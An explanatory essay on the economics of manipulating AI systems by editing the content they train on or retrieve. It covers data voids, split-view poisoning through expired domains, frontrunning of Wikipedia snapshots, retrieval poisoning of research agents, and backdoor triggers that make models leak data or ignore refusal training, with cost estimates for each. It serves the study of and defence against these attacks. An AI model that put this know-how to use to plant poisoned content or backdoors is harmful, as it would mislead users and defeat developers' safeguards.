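# The Economics of Manipulating AI Systems Through Cheap Content Edits

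## How outside content reaches an AI system's answers

Chatbots, AI search summaries and similar systems answer questions using text that outsiders wrote, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles and forum threads. Anyone who can change that text has some chance of changing the answers without hacking the system. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this by publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact (Germain recounts this in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Scientific American).

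The trick worked mainly because the systems searched for the subject and found almost nothing else about it. Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Such a subject is a data void, where so little reliable material exists that a few planted pages can dominate. The form of the answer also helped. A search engine sends people to the page behind a claim, where they can see that a man has ranked himself first on his own site and discount it. An AI answer may include a link, but Germain says people seldom follow it. Being early may also matter. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival page claiming the title, the AI answer still named Germain. He attributes this to the BBC article and blog posts that had by then repeated his claim, although the BBC article called it untrue.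 His explanation is a guess based on a single attempt, but if it is right, even a debunking can strengthen a planted claim.

### Training and retrieval

Outside text can enter when a developer trains the model, or when the finished system fetches material to answer a question.

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and makes small changes to the weights to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. The weights store what the model learns from the text, but not a record of which page it came from. Data poisoning means putting chosen material into a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

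Much of this text comes from crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that might end up in it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot. Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the web into a public archive, collected one batch between 2 and 18 June 2026 and released it on 22 June. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the batch contains 2.10 billion pages, including 479 million at addresses its crawler had never visited. A new page can therefore appear in a public archive within three weeks, though developers may not train on it.

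Image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as the images themselves. LAION-5B lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, explain that maintainers publish an index because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user of the dataset then downloads whatever the addresses serve on that day. In split-view poisoning, somebody changes the content after the maintainer has listed the address, so later downloaders receive something the maintainer never saw.

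Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers periodic snapshots, which are complete copies that anyone can download. The English edition makes them on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot before moderators undo it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

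After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller, higher-quality set of example answers and people's judgements of its output. Outsiders can contribute to this data too. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers may deliberately source it from large numbers of human participants (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A dishonest participant can poison the data by submitting misleading answers or judgements.

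Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. The system fetches documents or search results and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model uses both to write its answer, and its weights don't change. Some systems search only a closed collection that outsiders cannot write to, such as a company's own files. Others search the open web, including deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. Retrieval poisoning means placing or changing content so that a system fetches it and repeats it. An attacker cannot know in advance what a deep-research agent will search for, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that on many topics the searches keep returning the same few pages, however the user phrases the question.

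The same page can reach an AI system's answers through both training and search. OpenAI runs a crawler called GPTBot for training, another called OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results, and a third program that opens pages when a user's question requires it. Site owners can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If they allow both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

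### Delay, duration and correction

New text is slow to reach a model through training. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026, according to the company's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so a page published that February could not have been in the training data and could only be included in a later model's. Later facts reach a model only if someone supplies them. For example, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5, part of which the software developer Simon Willison has published, include a notice about export controls, with the explanation that Claude "knows about them only from this notice."

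The delay comes from training in batches, and a system that learns continuously does not have it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users had corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Retrieval is about as quick as that. Germain's page took a day at most, and OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to register a change in a site's robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers where they may go. (That figure concerns permissions rather than page content, so it is only a rough guide to how fast an edit would travel.)

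Content that enters through training also tends to stay. If a planted document changes the model's weights, the effect can last as long as people use the model, and the attacker pays nothing more. But later stages of training may remove the effect, and Anthropic lists surviving them among the difficulties an attacker faces. A fetched page, by contrast, works only while it stays online, keeps appearing in searches and faces no stronger competing content.

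Live retrieval and training differ most in what happens after somebody corrects the source. Suppose an editor removes a false sentence from a Wikipedia article. A system that fetches the article afterwards gets the corrected version, though an index may lag behind and other sites may have copied the falsehood. A snapshot taken before the correction keeps the false sentence permanently, and developers may go on training from it. A model that has already learned from the sentence also stays the same unless its developer notices the problem and either retrains it or finds a way to suppress the result. Restoring the old content at an expired web address only partly fixes the problem, because it protects people who download the content later but not those who already have the altered copy.

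### Who may write, and who checks

There are four main routes into these systems, and on each of them the attacker writes with permission.

Planted documents are pages written to end up in training data. Anyone can publish one on their own site without an editor reviewing it, so screening is left to the developer. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes removing duplicates and filtering the training data with classifiers. Such filters catch spam and copies more easily than a plausible planted page, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult. Attackers still have to get a page into the dataset. Anthropic argues that this has always limited them more than the number of documents they could insert, since an attacker sure of getting one page in could make it longer.

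An attacker can get content into an existing dataset by buying expired domains that are already on its list of addresses. When a domain's holder stops paying for it, anyone can take it over and decide what every address under it serves. In an image dataset, the buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, which the index fixes. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of controlling 0.01% of some large datasets at $60 in 2023 prices. Downloaders can detect changed files if a dataset includes cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original files that can be compared with what arrives. Of the datasets the researchers examined, only two small collections of faces included hashes of the images, and most of the download tools people used for those two ignored them. Maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers warned them, but three large datasets released after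 the warning became public had none.

Anyone can edit most wiki articles for free, and volunteers check changes after they go live, often within minutes. Human readers rarely see a bad edit before somebody removes it, but a snapshot taken for training data includes whatever is on the page at that moment. Chatbots can also retrieve wiki pages when they answer questions, so the same edit may reach an answer tomorrow and a training set next month.

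Retrieved content is anything an AI system might fetch when it receives a question. Some of it is on sites the attacker owns, as Germain's article was. Much of the rest is user-generated content (UGC), pages the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only the ordinary comment box or edit button to change these pages. A newcomer can add to a Reddit thread but cannot rewrite other people's posts, while Wikipedia also lets newcomers change existing text. The platform's moderators, the search engine's spam filters, and the AI system choosing among its sources all check this content, but they do not coordinate. A moderator has little reason to delete a mild restaurant recommendation and may not know that an AI system draws on the thread.

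### What the attacker wants

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the property they damage. An integrity violation makes a system produce output that suits the attacker, and an availability breakdown stops the system from working properly for other people. These categories are too coarse for estimating costs, because promoting a mattress and spreading a medical falsehood both count as integrity violations but meet very different levels of resistance.

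A promoter wants a product, firm or person to appear in answers to buying questions. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the report cites a source containing the planted text and also mentions the promoted name. The rest of the report can still be good, and the planted text may even be true, which makes it hard to police. But competitors want the same place in the answer and can promote their own pages, so spending by all of them may continue indefinitely.

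A false claim is harder to spread through AI systems when more accurate information on the topic is already online. Germain expects these systems to do well on a question such as what Plato's big ideas were, because many sources agree. He trusts them far less on product recommendations, recent news and local businesses, where there may be only a few pages to draw on.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. To plant one, an attacker has to get examples into the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a trigger could make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic gives the example of a phrase that makes a model leak sensitive data. Ordinary writing hardly ever contains the trigger, so almost nothing else in the training data counteracts the planted examples, and routine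 tests are likely to miss the backdoor. The attacker also has an extra task, because the backdoor has no effect until someone puts the trigger in the model's input.

Degrading a model's overall performance looks like the most expensive aim. Large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, as Carlini and colleagues point out, while a tiny amount of well-chosen material can cause specific mistakes. An attacker therefore does better by targeting specific damage. In one experiment, Anthropic and its partners trained models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This is degradation through a backdoor, and website owners could use such a phrase to make their pages unreadable to a model.

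### Hacking and honest publicity

Content editing differs from hacking in that the editor has permission to write on the site. Google defines hacked content as material that somebody places on a site without permission by exploiting security weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues also exclude website break-ins from their study, and note that including them would only make the attacks more successful. Prompt injection is more similar to content editing, but the attacker hides instructions in a page in the hope that the model will follow them, for example by sending private data somewhere. Retrieval poisoning can use the same page, but it supplies false or slanted evidence, which the model then uses as it would any other evidence.

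Manipulation is much harder to distinguish from publicity. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is writing and placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. The term covers both a hotel that states its prices clearly so that chatbots get them right and a firm that invents a clinical study. Honest and dishonest writers can also use the same techniques. Zhang and colleagues review earlier research which found that quotations, statistics and an authoritative tone can all affect whether an AI system uses a page.

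Google's spam policies prohibit deception and manipulation, and they explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search products. The trade publication PPC Land dates that clarification to 15 May 2026. The policies also forbid buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value. Both rules depend on a person's purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe, so any count of "manipulation" will include some ordinary marketing and miss some fraud. Google can lower a page's rank in its own results, but this doesn't stop someone who buys a domain to get content into a training set, because the page doesn't need to rank.

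### The price of influence

The economic question is what a unit of influence costs and how that cost changes with scale. A unit might be one more answer that names a product, or one more reader who comes away with a false belief. Writing the text is usually the cheap part, but the attacker also faces a placement cost, to get the content where an AI system will read it, and an upkeep cost, to maintain the effect. A planted page costs its author the same whether a hundred people or ten million ask the question it answers, so influence should get cheaper as more people turn to AI for information. But a bigger audience also attracts rival publicists and gives platforms more reason to check content, and both raise the cost.

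## The attacker's costs and gains as a formula

An attacker who wants money will plant content only if the expected gain minus the cost is above zero. Cormac Herley applies this condition to online crime in general in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Herley averages the gain over all attempts, including failures. The cost includes the attack itself, finding victims, and turning a success into cash.

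For content that an AI system fetches when someone asks a question, the two sides of the account are:

Gain = questions asked on the topic × exposure rate × conditional mention rate × share of readers who act × value per act

Cost = finding targets + (items needed × cost per item ÷ share surviving moderation and filtering) + upkeep + expected penalty

For planted training data, the exposure rate becomes the chance that the material gets into the training set, and the conditional mention rate becomes the chance that a model trained on that material gives the planted answer.

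### What a planted answer earns

The first term of the gain is the number of questions people ask AI systems about the topic while the planted content is in place. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the system fetches that content and passes it to the model. The conditional mention rate is the share of those runs in which the answer repeats the planted name or claim. Multiplying the three gives the number of answers that contain the attacker's message, and the last two terms convert those answers into money. The value per act should be the profit on an additional sale, so it subtracts the cost of the goods and excludes sales to people who would have bought the product anyway.

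Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, 1% of the readers who see the planted name act on it, and each act is worth $50 to the attacker. These three values are illustrative, but the exposure rate of 0.606 and the conditional mention rate of 0.506 come from controlled experiments. At these rates, the system fetches the planted content 6,060 times and repeats the planted name in about 3,066 answers. About 31 readers act, and the attacker gains about $1,530, or 15 cents per question.

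Because the terms multiply, raising any one of them by 10% raises the gain by 10%. But some can move much further than others:

| Change to the example | Gain |
|---|---|
| No change | $1,533 |
| Exposure and conditional mention rates both rise to 1 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% of readers act instead of 1% | $153 |
| Each act is worth $500 instead of $50 | $15,332 |
| People ask 1 million questions instead of 10,000 | $153,318 |

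Even a perfect attack on the AI system would earn only about three times as much as the one in the example. The size of the audience, its willingness to act and the value of each action can differ between topics by a factor of a hundred or more. A high success rate in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that an attack would be profitable.

### What it costs

The attacker first has to find a topic, ideally a data void that many people with money to spend ask about. The attacker can easily spot a data void by asking a chatbot the question and reading the answer. Finding out how many other people ask it, and what they do next, is harder. Topics that attract many buyers also tend to have plenty of pages already, so they are less likely to be data voids.

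Herley shows how this search can use up the profit. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. For comparison, a mammogram is positive in about 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of those without it, a ratio of only 14.5. The attacker can insist on a stricter sign, but will then miss most of the good targets. If one target in 100 is worth attacking, however, a ratio of 5 is enough.

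The next cost is the items, which may be pages, posts or training documents. If the attack needs 10 in place and moderators and filters remove half, the attacker must submit 20. This assumes that each item survives or fails independently, but a moderator who spots one planted post may delete everything from the same account. *ShadowMerge* (2026), a paper on planting false memories in AI agents, calculates the cost of an item by multiplying the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a language model reads and writes to produce it by the provider's charge per token. The result is small, but it leaves out placement costs, such as establishing an account that a forum's moderators trust.

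The number of items needed depends on how well the attacker chooses them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest worker who marks which of two answers is better. The developer trains a scoring model on these marks and then trains the language model to get high scores from it. The cost of the attack is the number of marks the worker reverses. Many different sets of reversals have the same effect on the scoring model, so the attack with the lowest cost is the smallest of these sets. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve, and the paper derives lower and upper bounds on the minimum cost. Careful choice reduces the number of reversals most when the dataset is large and the scoring model uses few features, because many of the marks are then redundant. However, the paper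 assumes that the worker can see the whole labelled dataset, which few workers could.

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fix the number of planted examples and ask which ones work best. When they fine-tuned the small Llama 3 8B model, a backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they chose. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from 900 candidates, and testing each combination means training a model and measuring the result. They therefore count the attacker's cost in test runs, and they found strong combinations within a few hundred runs. An attacker can plant fewer examples by running more tests, so an attack that uses few examples isn't always cheap.

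Upkeep covers costs such as replacing deleted posts and keeping sites online. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, such as a fine or the removal of the attacker's genuine site from search results.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the attacker spends $100 on finding the topic and $300 on upkeep. The attacker needs ten items to survive and only half do, so making twenty at $10 each costs $200. A 2% chance of losing $10,000 adds an expected cost of $200. The total is $800, which leaves a profit of about $730. The attacker breaks even at about 5,200 questions. If the number of questions doubles to 20,000 and costs stay the same, the gain doubles to $3,066 and the profit roughly triples to $2,270.

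Moderation can reverse that result. If only 5% of items survive in the original example, the items cost $2,000 and the attacker loses about $1,070. But the people who could remove the items may have little reason to try. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson expects problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, for example, the burden of proof was on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Forum moderators are in roughly the same position as the British banks, because the loss from a planted recommendation falls on someone who read it in a chatbot's answer.

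### When costs scale badly

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked barely raises the cost. In symbols, C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Spam is scalable, but an attack that needs work on each victim costs twice as much when the number of victims doubles. More generally, an attack scales well in any quantity that can double with little change in the attacker's cost, and badly if the cost at least doubles too. Attacks through fetched content scale well in the number of people asking, which is why the profit tripled in the example.

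The cost of planting training data depends largely on whether the attacker needs a share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. If an attack needs 0.01% of the documents, that means 100 in a corpus of a million and 100,000 in a corpus of a billion. The attacker's cost then rises in proportion to the corpus, while the attacker gains nothing from its size. If 250 documents are enough for either corpus, the larger one is no more expensive to poison. *TARE* (2026), a study of defences against backdoors, supports the view that a fixed number is enough. In its experiments, the attack reached its full effect at 250 planted documents and grew no stronger up to 5,000. The finding that corpus size hardly matters comes from earlier work that the paper cites. *TARE* therefore describes filtering as "a constant-factor tax". If a filter removes nine in ten planted documents, the attacker must submit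 2,500 instead of 250, whatever the size of the corpus.

The cost of an attack usually grows with the number of topics it covers. A page about mattresses won't influence answers about dentists, so covering 100 topics takes roughly 100 times as many items. Language models make each item cheaper to write, but every added topic still raises the total cost. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that attackers who have to work on each target can profit only if a few targets are worth far more than the rest and the attackers can identify them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned. By the same logic, attackers who work topic by topic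 should prefer subjects where a single customer is worth thousands of dollars.

One page can influence several AI systems that fetch from the same sites, but they may react to it differently. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to choose between a well-known skincare brand and an invented one with identical specifications. They then added made-up clinical evidence to the invented brand's description. With moderately worded claims, the invented brand won 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash. More aggressive claims raised the figure for GPT-4o-mini to 92.5% but cut it to 8.8% for Claude Sonnet. Newer models may behave differently, but if these differences persist, an attacker will have to write separate pages for different systems or settle for one that works moderately well on all of them.

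Fetched content also costs more the longer it stays up, because the attacker has to maintain it, although the gain continues too. Planted training data needs no upkeep, but the attacker earns nothing from it until the developer releases a model trained on it.

### What email spam earned

Email spam is a useful comparison because researchers have measured how much money it makes. In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, the part of the network they monitored sent almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, and their orders would have brought in $2,732.

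That comes to about $8 per million emails. The market rate for sending a million was about $80, so a campaign that paid it would have lost money. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided paying that rate. They estimated that the whole campaign, run continuously, would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share.

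The study also provides a rough check on the 1% in the worked example. About 0.27% of the roughly 10,500 people who reached the pharmacy site tried to buy. At that rate, the example would bring in about $410, well below its costs of $800. But people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation may be readier to buy than people who receive an unwanted email, although the site's visitors had already shown interest by clicking a link.

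Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, drew on studies of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of that revenue. Herley cites a lower figure, in the tens of millions, for the spammers' own revenue. An attack can do a lot of harm while earning the attacker very little. The profit formula omits that harm because it includes only what the attacker receives.

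### Competition for the recommended places

The analysis so far assumes that only one attacker targets a topic. In what economists call a contest, several parties spend money to win a prize, and the losers don't get their money back. In a standard model associated with Gordon Tullock, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A seller who spends x while rivals together spend Y can expect a net gain of Vx/(x + Y) − x, where V is the value of the prize. This is highest when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal sellers, each therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value.

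Suppose the prize is the $1,533 from the worked example and the answer recommends only one product. Two sellers would together spend half of the prize. Ten would spend 90% of it, and each could expect a profit of about $15. If the recommendation always went to the biggest spender, equal rivals would on average spend the entire prize. When an answer has room for several products, losing costs sellers less, so they have less reason to outspend each other, though they still have some.

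Competition also keeps profit per seller nearly constant as the audience grows. Suppose it costs $50 to enter the contest and sellers keep joining as long as they can expect a profit. With a prize of $1,533, five sellers enter and each can expect to keep about $11. If twice as many people ask the question, the prize and total spending double, but seven sellers enter and each can expect to keep about $13. Herley similarly argues that independent cybercriminals who pursue the same victims reduce each other's returns.

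*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon et al., 2026) models a contest for citations in AI answers. Publishers share citations worth a fixed total of 1, and each incurs a cost for moving its page away from what the publisher originally wanted to say. Their combined payoff is therefore 1 minus all their costs, so competing for citations leaves them worse off as a group. If the platform cites only the page closest to its answer, there may be no stable outcome, and publishers may keep revising their pages indefinitely. These revisions would add to upkeep even if no moderator intervened.

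Made-up evidence is tempting to sellers because it is cheap. Chu and Hou estimate that it shifted the models' choices as much as a 15.3% price cut. On a $50 product, that discount would cost the seller $7.65 per sale, while the false claim costs the same no matter how many people buy.

The advantage shrinks when rivals do the same. In another of Chu and Hou's experiments, the models chose from a list of one well-known real brand and nine invented ones, again with identical specifications. They always picked the real brand until an invented one added made-up evidence, which cut the real brand's share of recommendations to 19.8%. That share recovered to 55.0% when three invented brands did this and to 93.8% when all nine did. By Chu and Hou's measure, the payoff to an invented brand fell from 0.802 when it alone made such claims to 0.007 when all nine did. But invented brands that held back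 while others made the claims got no recommendations. The real brand kept a neutral description throughout and still won when all nine made claims, so unknown sellers are under the most pressure to join in. The researchers put the descriptions directly into the models' input, so the experiment leaves out competition to get fetched.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) found a similar decline for web pages competing for space in AI answers. The visibility gained from existing methods fell steadily as the share of competitors who optimised their pages rose from zero to 80%. At 80%, visibility from single-technique methods was below the unoptimised baseline. The paper's own method, which accounts for rivals' pages, did better, so sellers have a reason to keep paying for more sophisticated help.

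### Attackers who do not need a profit

A government spreading propaganda or an activist trying to embarrass a company doesn't have to satisfy Herley's profit condition, and Herley treats such attackers separately. They also don't have to turn success into money, which is difficult. For them, something like the share of readers who believe the claim replaces the last two terms of the gain, and their spending depends on their budget rather than a break-even point. In the worked example, $800 buys about 3,066 answers that carry the planted claim, or 26 cents per answer. A state might consider that cheap even if the answers never produced a sale. It could also target topics that no seller would bother with, and continue after competition had driven sellers out.

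Anderson's example of such an attacker is Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers. He needs only one software flaw to get it. The software has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, so Paddy can expect to find one by working 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing a year but will probably not have found the same flaw. Anderson puts the chance that he has at 10%, but the figures imply about 1%, which strengthens the argument. Someone who wants to plant a single falsehood has a similar advantage, since they need only one neglected topic while the defenders have to watch them all. Herley's point that many easy attacks are unprofitable doesn't apply to Paddy, because he doesn't plan to sell the list.

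Anderson also thinks governments have a bias towards attack. An intelligence agency gets credit for its own successful operations, while foreign operations against its country may never become known. The bias is stronger in small countries, which have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to target.

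## What it costs to buy or edit training data: expired domains and Wikipedia

For years, researchers studying data poisoning wrote hundreds of papers on what planted examples could do to a model, but they assumed an attacker could get the examples into the training set and overlooked what that would cost. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money could do it. Their paper, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, is the source of the $60 price for controlling 0.01% of a large image dataset. It also estimates how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter in the copies that developers train on.

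### Buying pictures by the domain

The price of split-view poisoning depends on how many of a dataset's addresses are on expired domains that anyone can buy. The researchers looked up every domain name in ten datasets from two distant data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a name as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar, a company that sells domain names, had it for sale. They left out names held by squatters for resale, because those are often slow and expensive to buy. They ranked the remaining domains by the number of listed images per dollar and assumed that the attacker would buy from the top.

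At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy expired domains hosting 0.01% of the roughly 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. That is 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each per year. The same amount would buy 0.01% of COYO-700M, which lists 747 million images, or 74,700 images at 0.08 cents each. The price per image rises once the attacker has bought the cheapest domains. A budget of $1,000 buys at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 204,000 images at up to 0.49 cents each.

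The table gives the minimum share of each dataset that $1,000 would buy. Multiplying that share by the dataset's size gives the minimum number of images.

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
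| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

An attacker can buy a larger share of an older dataset because more of its domains have lapsed, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are therefore easier to poison. But each image costs more in the older datasets because they are small. An image costs about 38 cents in CC-3M and 0.13 cents in COYO-700M, so an attack that needs a fixed number of images is cheapest on the large, recent datasets.

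Even a newly released dataset can include expired domains. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, so the domains collected earliest had time to expire.

### Who downloads the pictures

A buyer can affect only the downloads that happen after the purchase. To measure these, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request for a year. Their server answered each image request with "not found", so they did not poison anything.

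The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month. Most of them probably came from img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading image lists, but some came from web crawlers and other internet users. To filter those out, the researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including something from each domain. At least half of its requests to their domains also had to be for that dataset. For CC-3M, these tests cut the number of IP addresses from 2,401 a month to 64.

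By this count, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and CC-3M at least 29 times. Across all the datasets, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. At ten downloads a month, the buyer who spent $60 on LAION-400M images would reach about 120 downloads a year, for 50 cents each. The logs don't show who was downloading, so a download for a student's experiment counts the same as one for a company's product. The lists with billions of images had fewer full downloads, because people often take a smaller selection such as LAION-Aesthetics, which might not include a planted picture.

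### What 1,000 pictures can do

The researchers also tested whether an attacker could manipulate a model by controlling the images but not their captions. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text, on an altered copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on domains that could be bought, and replaced all 1,000 images with copies of a single unrelated image. The attack succeeded if the trained model labelled that image an apple.

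The attack worked for six out of ten labels, and each attempt used only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a parallel test, ten harmless pictures replaced images whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe, to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag the harmless pictures as sexual content. The paper's main text gives a success rate above 90%, but its appendix gives 90%, or nine out of ten pictures.

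This test also suggests that $60 is too low a price for a targeted attack. At 0.15 cents each, 1,000 images would cost $1.50, but the attacker needs images with particular captions, which may be on more expensive domains. The researchers budgeted up to $1,000 for ten labels, or $100 per label, which is nearly 70 times as much. They don't report how much of it they needed, so the true price lies somewhere in between, which is still small. However, the results come from a single training run with ten targets of each kind. The model matches images to text, so the results don't show what the same money would do to a chatbot.

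### Looking for real attacks

The attack had been possible for years, so the researchers checked whether anyone had already tried it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. They found one among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images. Its new owner was a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. A developer downloading the dataset would have received the advertisement paired with the old caption, but the squatter probably had no interest in training data.

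For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the original release from November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022, and found no such domain. But 183 million of the images had changed in some way by August, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand domains closely. They would probably have noticed a large attack, but they could have missed one that used 1,000 images. Their search also didn't cover the years since.

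### What it costs to check the pictures

Cryptographic hashes stop this attack if the download program discards every file that doesn't match. But a site owner who resizes a picture or saves it at a different quality also changes its hash, so the program would discard those pictures too.

Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M files from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. That is why the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when an image is resized. Checking these discards fewer images, but an attacker can alter a planted image so that its perceptual hash matches the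 original's.

The loss can be far greater for text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset of 122 million documents from German university websites. They release the addresses and a hash of each text, but not the texts, because it's unclear whether European copyright law allows it. When they tried to recover a sample in August 2026, they could download 36% of the web pages, and only 5% gave exactly the original text. For PDFs, the figures were 40% and 8%. The original PDF file was still available for 23% of the records, but the software that reads text from PDFs doesn't always produce the same result twice, so the hashes don't always match. Hashing the PDF files instead of their text would have kept almost three times as many PDFs, though it wouldn't help with web pages that people keep updating.

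The reviewers who accepted Carlini and colleagues' paper for a security conference objected that the attack reveals no new weakness, because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They compared the attack to SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases that remains common even though programmers know how to prevent it. An attacker's costs depend on the checks that people actually use, whether or not the weakness is new.

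### Image lists in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of buyable domains since 2023. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a crawl of DataComp, another large list of image addresses. By 3 April 2026 the crawl had tried 372 million addresses and downloaded a file from 76.1% of them. Another 2.9%, about 10.9 million, failed because the domain name lookup found nothing. Carlini and colleagues' highest figure for a large dataset was 1.51%. The increase fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that lists decay with age, but the two numbers aren't fully comparable. A single failed lookup may be a temporary fault, which is why the earlier study required four. Oh and colleagues also did not check how many of the names were for sale.

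TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, according to the security company Infoblox. Infoblox estimates that one group spent more than $7 million on over 10,000 domains, or roughly $700 each. Those buyers want names that still attract visitors and rank well in searches. Someone who wants to poison a dataset doesn't need traffic or search rankings, so they can buy names nobody else wants, which helps explain how $60 could be enough.

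Developers still use these lists. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have disclosed training these image generators on parts of LAION-5B. New projects also download pictures from lists. *Theia* (2026), for example, gathered 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs. Its download program checks that each file has arrived complete, but a complete file may not be the original picture.

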